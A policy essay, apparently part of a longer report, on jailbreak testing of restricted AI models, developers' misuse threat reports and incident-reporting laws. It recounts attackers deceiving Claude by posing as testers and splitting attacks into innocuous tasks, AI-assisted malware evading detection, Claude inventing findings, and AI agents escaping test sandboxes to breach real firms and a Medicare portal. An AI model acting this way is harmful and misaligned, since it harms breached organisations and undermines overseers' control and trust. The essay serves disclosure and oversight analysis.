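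Approved users also have less reason to look for ways round a model's safeguards. Their version blocks fewer requests, so they seldom need one, and the access programmes are meant for testing software and networks, not the model. Amazon already had access to Mythos as a trusted partner, but the bypass it reported was for the public model, Fable 5.

The main danger with a restricted model is that an approved user could misuse it or a thief could take over an approved account. Neither would need a jailbreak for much of the work, and only the developer can see this kind of misuse in its records. The absence of jailbreak reports is therefore weak evidence that a restricted model is safe. Knowing how many approved accounts the developer had suspended, and why, would be more useful.

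The best reply is that a few skilled testers can find more than a large crowd of casual users. If 20 experts each had a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak, at least one would find it 88% of the time. AISI's record against OpenAI's models supports this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is more robust than its predecessor.

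The calculation assumes that the testers search independently. Experts with similar training and tools may all miss the same trick, while a hobbyist with an unusual idea might find it. Developers also choose their testers and can stop inviting them, as the September reports about AISI suggest. Some developers control what testers may publish. Vetted testers can do much of the searching that the public would do, but without the same freedom to report what they find.

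A developer could partly solve this by giving several outside organisations lasting access to a restricted model and the right to publish their findings without its approval. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by promising to prioritise safety testers when it expands access. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the testers as well as the partners.

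### Safety or salesmanship?

Some critics think restriction mainly helps the developer. Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that journalists had uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. He rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

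One of his readers replied that he couldn't know Mythos was no better without the data he said was missing. That is fair, but restriction also makes such claims hard to settle, because most experts could not run the model themselves. Testers with access generally supported Anthropic. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its attack simulations, and the security company XBOW called the model a significant step up on the company's own test.

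Meserole gave the sceptics some support when he told Congress that the latest models followed a long-standing trend. His clearest example is a software engineering test on which Mythos scored 93%, compared with the 87% researchers had forecast for early 2026. AISI's results are better evidence on this question because it measured hacking directly, and it saw an unusually large jump. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious in April, even though its lead over OpenAI proved short.

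Both companies also make money from restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access let them keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still sell them, while they were considering stock market listings. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and has made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

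Anthropic answered that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, but that it wanted to release the model generally as soon as possible. It withheld details of unpatched flaws because attackers could use them, but for many it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding was serious.

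Anthropic's timetable makes its answer less convincing. On 2 June it still said it had not developed the necessary safeguards, and on 9 June it put Fable 5 on general sale. A company trying to profit from scarcity would probably have waited longer. But if the missing safeguards were the reason for the restriction, Anthropic should have explained what had changed in a week.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and paused some training for two weeks out of caution. It also admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction for defenders than it ultimately intended, which doesn't help sell the model. This caution did set OpenAI back, but that doesn't rule out a commercial motive for deciding which customers get the strongest version.

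A better test is whether the companies loosen their restrictions as comparable models become available elsewhere. Anthropic has begun to do so. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview, and verified individuals can now apply for Mythos models through Defense Access. OpenAI has moved more slowly with its flagship. It has not yet extended Astra's reduced refusals to Daybreak Blue, and it applies the same limit to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. That limit will be much harder to defend on safety grounds if open-weight models reach Astra's level.

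## What do developers disclose about misuse, and what does the law require?

Developers hold most of the evidence about who misuses their models, and outsiders usually see it only when a developer chooses to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google voluntarily publish some of it in threat reports, which describe users they have caught and banned. The law requires much less disclosure. By December 2026, California, New York and the EU had all written reporting duties for frontier developers, but these duties cover serious incidents, which generally don't include jailbreaks that have harmed nobody.

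### What goes into a threat report

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a scam it named "Date Bait" and a covert influence campaign it named "Fish Food". The attackers typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and some used several companies' models, so a single developer sees only part of such an operation.

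Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic gives each group of attackers a "Generative Threat Group" (GTG) number. It also tries to estimate uplift, which is how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

The entry for GTG-20006, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage, is an example of a full case. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic names the group's malware and describes how the group used AI to choose targets, break in, copy data and keep its access. When a security product detected the malware, the group's AI agents modified it until the product no longer detected it. The entry ends with a section for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other defenders can look for in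 their own records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers.

Google's threat analysts also investigate break-ins at other organisations, so they can sometimes describe misuse from the victim's side. In November 2025, they reported on PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that sent Gemini requests to rewrite the malware's code so that security software would not detect it.

Anthropic leaves most victims unnamed, which is reasonable when a company is still repairing its systems. Omitting how long a group used Claude before anyone noticed is harder to justify. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model through a customer's account, but the entry for GTG-20006 does not include a comparable figure. Readers need this figure to judge how well a developer's monitoring works, and attackers would learn very little from it.

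Threat reports are also a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. A separate Anthropic analysis covers a broader sample of 832 accounts it banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but this still includes only accounts Anthropic caught.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. The statement may be true, and those models have stronger safeguards, but Mythos had few users and Fable was on sale for only part of the period.

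### How outsiders can check a case

Some cases leave public evidence. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts on X whose text matches comments that OpenAI says a banned account generated with ChatGPT. Only OpenAI can show that ChatGPT wrote the posts, although anyone can confirm that they exist.

GTG-20006 broke into firms that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to send malware to guests. Microsoft may have seen the same attacks, since it described this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account makes it much more likely that the attacks took place, but it doesn't establish what Claude contributed.

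Governments sometimes support a developer's claims too. Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI labs of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. In the same week, three US agencies made a similar accusation in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had promised in June to let government partners see its threat reports early and the agencies may have relied partly on its evidence.

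### The dispute over GTG-1002

The best-known threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it while banning accounts and notifying victims. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

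The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

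Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation. Measured by time, the person in that example did about 1% to 14% of the work. The estimate also appears to leave out the time spent building the attack software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building it was the hardest part and needed a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

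Security researchers objected mainly to the lack of evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the attackers had used only off-the-shelf techniques and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's work had been. Anthropic did not answer the news site BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

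Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody could act on the findings. Sharing the indicators privately also avoided telling the attackers which of their servers Anthropic had identified. But a small utility with no such agreement received no indicators to search for, and independent researchers still couldn't verify Anthropic's account.

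The attribution to China also depends largely on trust. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. He said there was other evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to detect them, and suggested they may have wanted the attention.

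Some critics dismissed the report as marketing, and Anthropic does benefit when readers conclude that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. A company writing only to advertise its model would probably have left that out.

Politicians used the report before anyone had settled these doubts. Senator Chris Murphy cited it as a reason to make AI regulation a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted rules favouring their own companies were manipulating him. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Neither Murphy nor LeCun could verify the report, and more public evidence would have helped show which of them was right.

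Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check. It has sections for attackers' internet addresses and Telegram groups, and an Associated Press story carried by WDBO mentions snippets of malicious code and prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier criticism prompted the change.

### When companies' own agents broke into other systems

In summer 2026, several developers had to disclose attacks by their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools). The attacks happened because the developers failed to contain the agents, not because customers or other outsiders misused them. The cases are still useful for comparing early and late disclosure, because the companies faced similar decisions and many of the dates are public.

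OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The models were attempting hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

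In the most serious incident, a model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It published before it had reached one of the organisations, and withheld the names of all three.

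Google took much longer to disclose its incidents. During one of Irregular's tests in May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, in one case by guessing passwords. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after the newspaper asked about them. A Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

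Google argued that it didn't need to announce the incidents because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it detected that the systems were real. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, but the comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems. Google's claim that the model behaved well may be correct, but outsiders could not question it until a reporter contacted the company.

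OpenAI's delay in reporting a breach of Australia's Medicare system is the best-documented case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September.

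OpenAI sent that notice to an address the agency uses for security tips from the public, and called the problem a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had reported the breach by 24 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

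| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI, Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breach | April | May | 19 June |
| Company knew | 24 July | End of July | By 12 August |
| First notice outside the company | 27 July, to Irregular and victims | Said it had notified authorities; date not public | 10 September, to Services Australia |
| Public knew | 30 July | 18 September | By 24 September |
| Time from company to public | 6 days | About 7 weeks | About 6 weeks |

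OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its search was bigger than Anthropic's, covering billions of test and training runs. But at least 29 days passed after its staff recorded this breach. Anthropic showed that a company can warn victims within days and correct the details later. Anthropic's first account was incomplete, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth incident that the company reported afterwards.

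Developers can have good reason to delay a public announcement, since describing an unrepaired flaw in a Medicare server could attract other attackers, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling Medicare. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. In such cases, the victim may learn of the breach only if the developer tells it.

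These incidents also provide some of the clearest evidence that publication can lead other companies to look for the same problem. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own review, which found breaches dating back three months. OpenAI didn't need to include a working attack in its announcement to show competitors what kind of failure to search for.

### What the inquiries found

Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly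 unacceptable".

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was re-examining its agents' activity back to November 2025. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of such breaches.

The Australian government set up a task force, began reviewing its own computer systems and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The breach also gave it more reason to introduce AI safety legislation, which it plans for 2027. The government's own conduct came under scrutiny too. Documents it released on 23 November show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials can have their own reasons not to disclose a breach, and these dates became public only because a senator had asked for the documents.

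California sued OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents. By then, the Hugging Face attack had exposed a gap in the state's AI law.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the first US law to require frontier developers to report safety incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its narrower scope a mistake.

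The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains the gap. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe is a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths or injuries.

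Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. These assessment summaries could include a jailbreak found before release if the developer thought it important enough.

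New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators brought the final version close to California's law, so a harmless jailbreak probably isn't a reportable incident in New York either. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

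In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. Reporting laws let the company decide whether an event meets the law's definition of an incident, but an auditor with access to internal records could find incidents that the company had wrongly classified as minor. The public would benefit only if the auditor could publish that conclusion or had to pass it to a regulator.

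### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

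A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. It sets different deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

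The five-day category could cover something like the Hugging Face attack, which makes the EU's rules broader than California's in this respect. But a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't normally qualify. The authorities must handle incident reports confidentially, so the public doesn't automatically see them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused.

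The code also protects some outside researchers. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators access to their models after release and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or publication. A company can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase a serious risk or there is another exceptional reason. This limit is close to the fixed embargo used in software security. Disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat, which removes the ambiguity in Anthropic's bounty policy. However, the code protects evaluators a company has admitted, so an uninvited tester like the water engineer may not qualify.

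### The executive order of 2 June

US federal policy relies mostly on cooperation. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose whether to have their models examined before release. The order's clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities can help when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, since one report can reach many organisations that need to repair it. The clearinghouse is less suited to jailbreaks, which exploit weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards.

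Anthropic has accepted broader duties than the order imposes, because it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks whether or not anyone has been harmed. Lutnick can restore the export controls if Anthropic breaks its promises, so failing to report a jailbreak could put the company's products at risk even if California's law would not cover that jailbreak. No competitor is known to have accepted the same terms.

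### How much would these laws catch?

California's SB 53 was not yet in effect during the GTG-1002 campaign, the most famous misuse case, and would probably not cover a similar campaign in 2027. The attackers stole data from a handful of organisations, with no reported injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The campaign might count as a serious cyberattack under the EU code.

The water engineer's finding would not trigger any of these duties if she only reported it to Alder. If a saboteur then used her jailbreak to disable one town's pumps for a week, the cost would be far below $1 billion, so Alder would probably still have nothing to report in California unless many people died. The EU's two-day deadline would apply only if the disruption was serious and irreversible, though another category might cover the harm to residents.

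These deadlines also start only when a company discovers or learns of an incident, so a developer can avoid them by not looking for incidents. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August and would have been two weeks late. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's staff recorded the breach. Anthropic also missed its first incidents for about three months, though it acted quickly after discovering them.

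In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they could break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed Wiener's earlier, broader bill in 2024. A duty to monitor would address the larger delay in both cases. OpenAI's support is welcome, though that same month its security team knew about the Medicare breach and had not told the Australian government.

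California is still deciding how to implement SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The details could matter as much as the deadlines. For example, an anonymised summary that counts incidents across the industry won't show the public which developers respond slowly.

### Does confidential reporting satisfy both sides?

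Reporting to a regulator is an attractive compromise because someone outside the company learns that a safeguard failed, but attackers don't get the technique. A regulator that receives reports from several developers can also notice that the same jailbreak works on all their models, which the developers may not be able to see individually.

Current laws do little for advocates of publication, because most jailbreaks never reach the regulator. It would help to lower the reporting threshold so that developers could report universal jailbreaks and serious near misses in confidence, even when nobody has been harmed. Developers would object to the paperwork, and a small office could easily receive more reports than it could read. Limiting the duty to jailbreaks that provide real uplift would reduce the number of reports, but someone independent would then have to check how developers assess uplift.

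Regulators also need staff who can use the reports they receive. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, even though it reported an actual break-in and the agency had its own security team. A state emergency office that received a report of a biological jailbreak would need specialists to assess it. Acting too quickly is also a danger, as in the Fable case.

Confidentiality is most useful for prompts, victims' names and unrepaired flaws, but is much harder to justify for the fact that an incident occurred. In a post on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed which models were involved, what they had done and when the company had found out, without identifying the victims. A regulator could require every developer to publish the same information by a fixed deadline, perhaps the 30 business days in the EU code, and allow extensions only when publication would create a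 specific danger.
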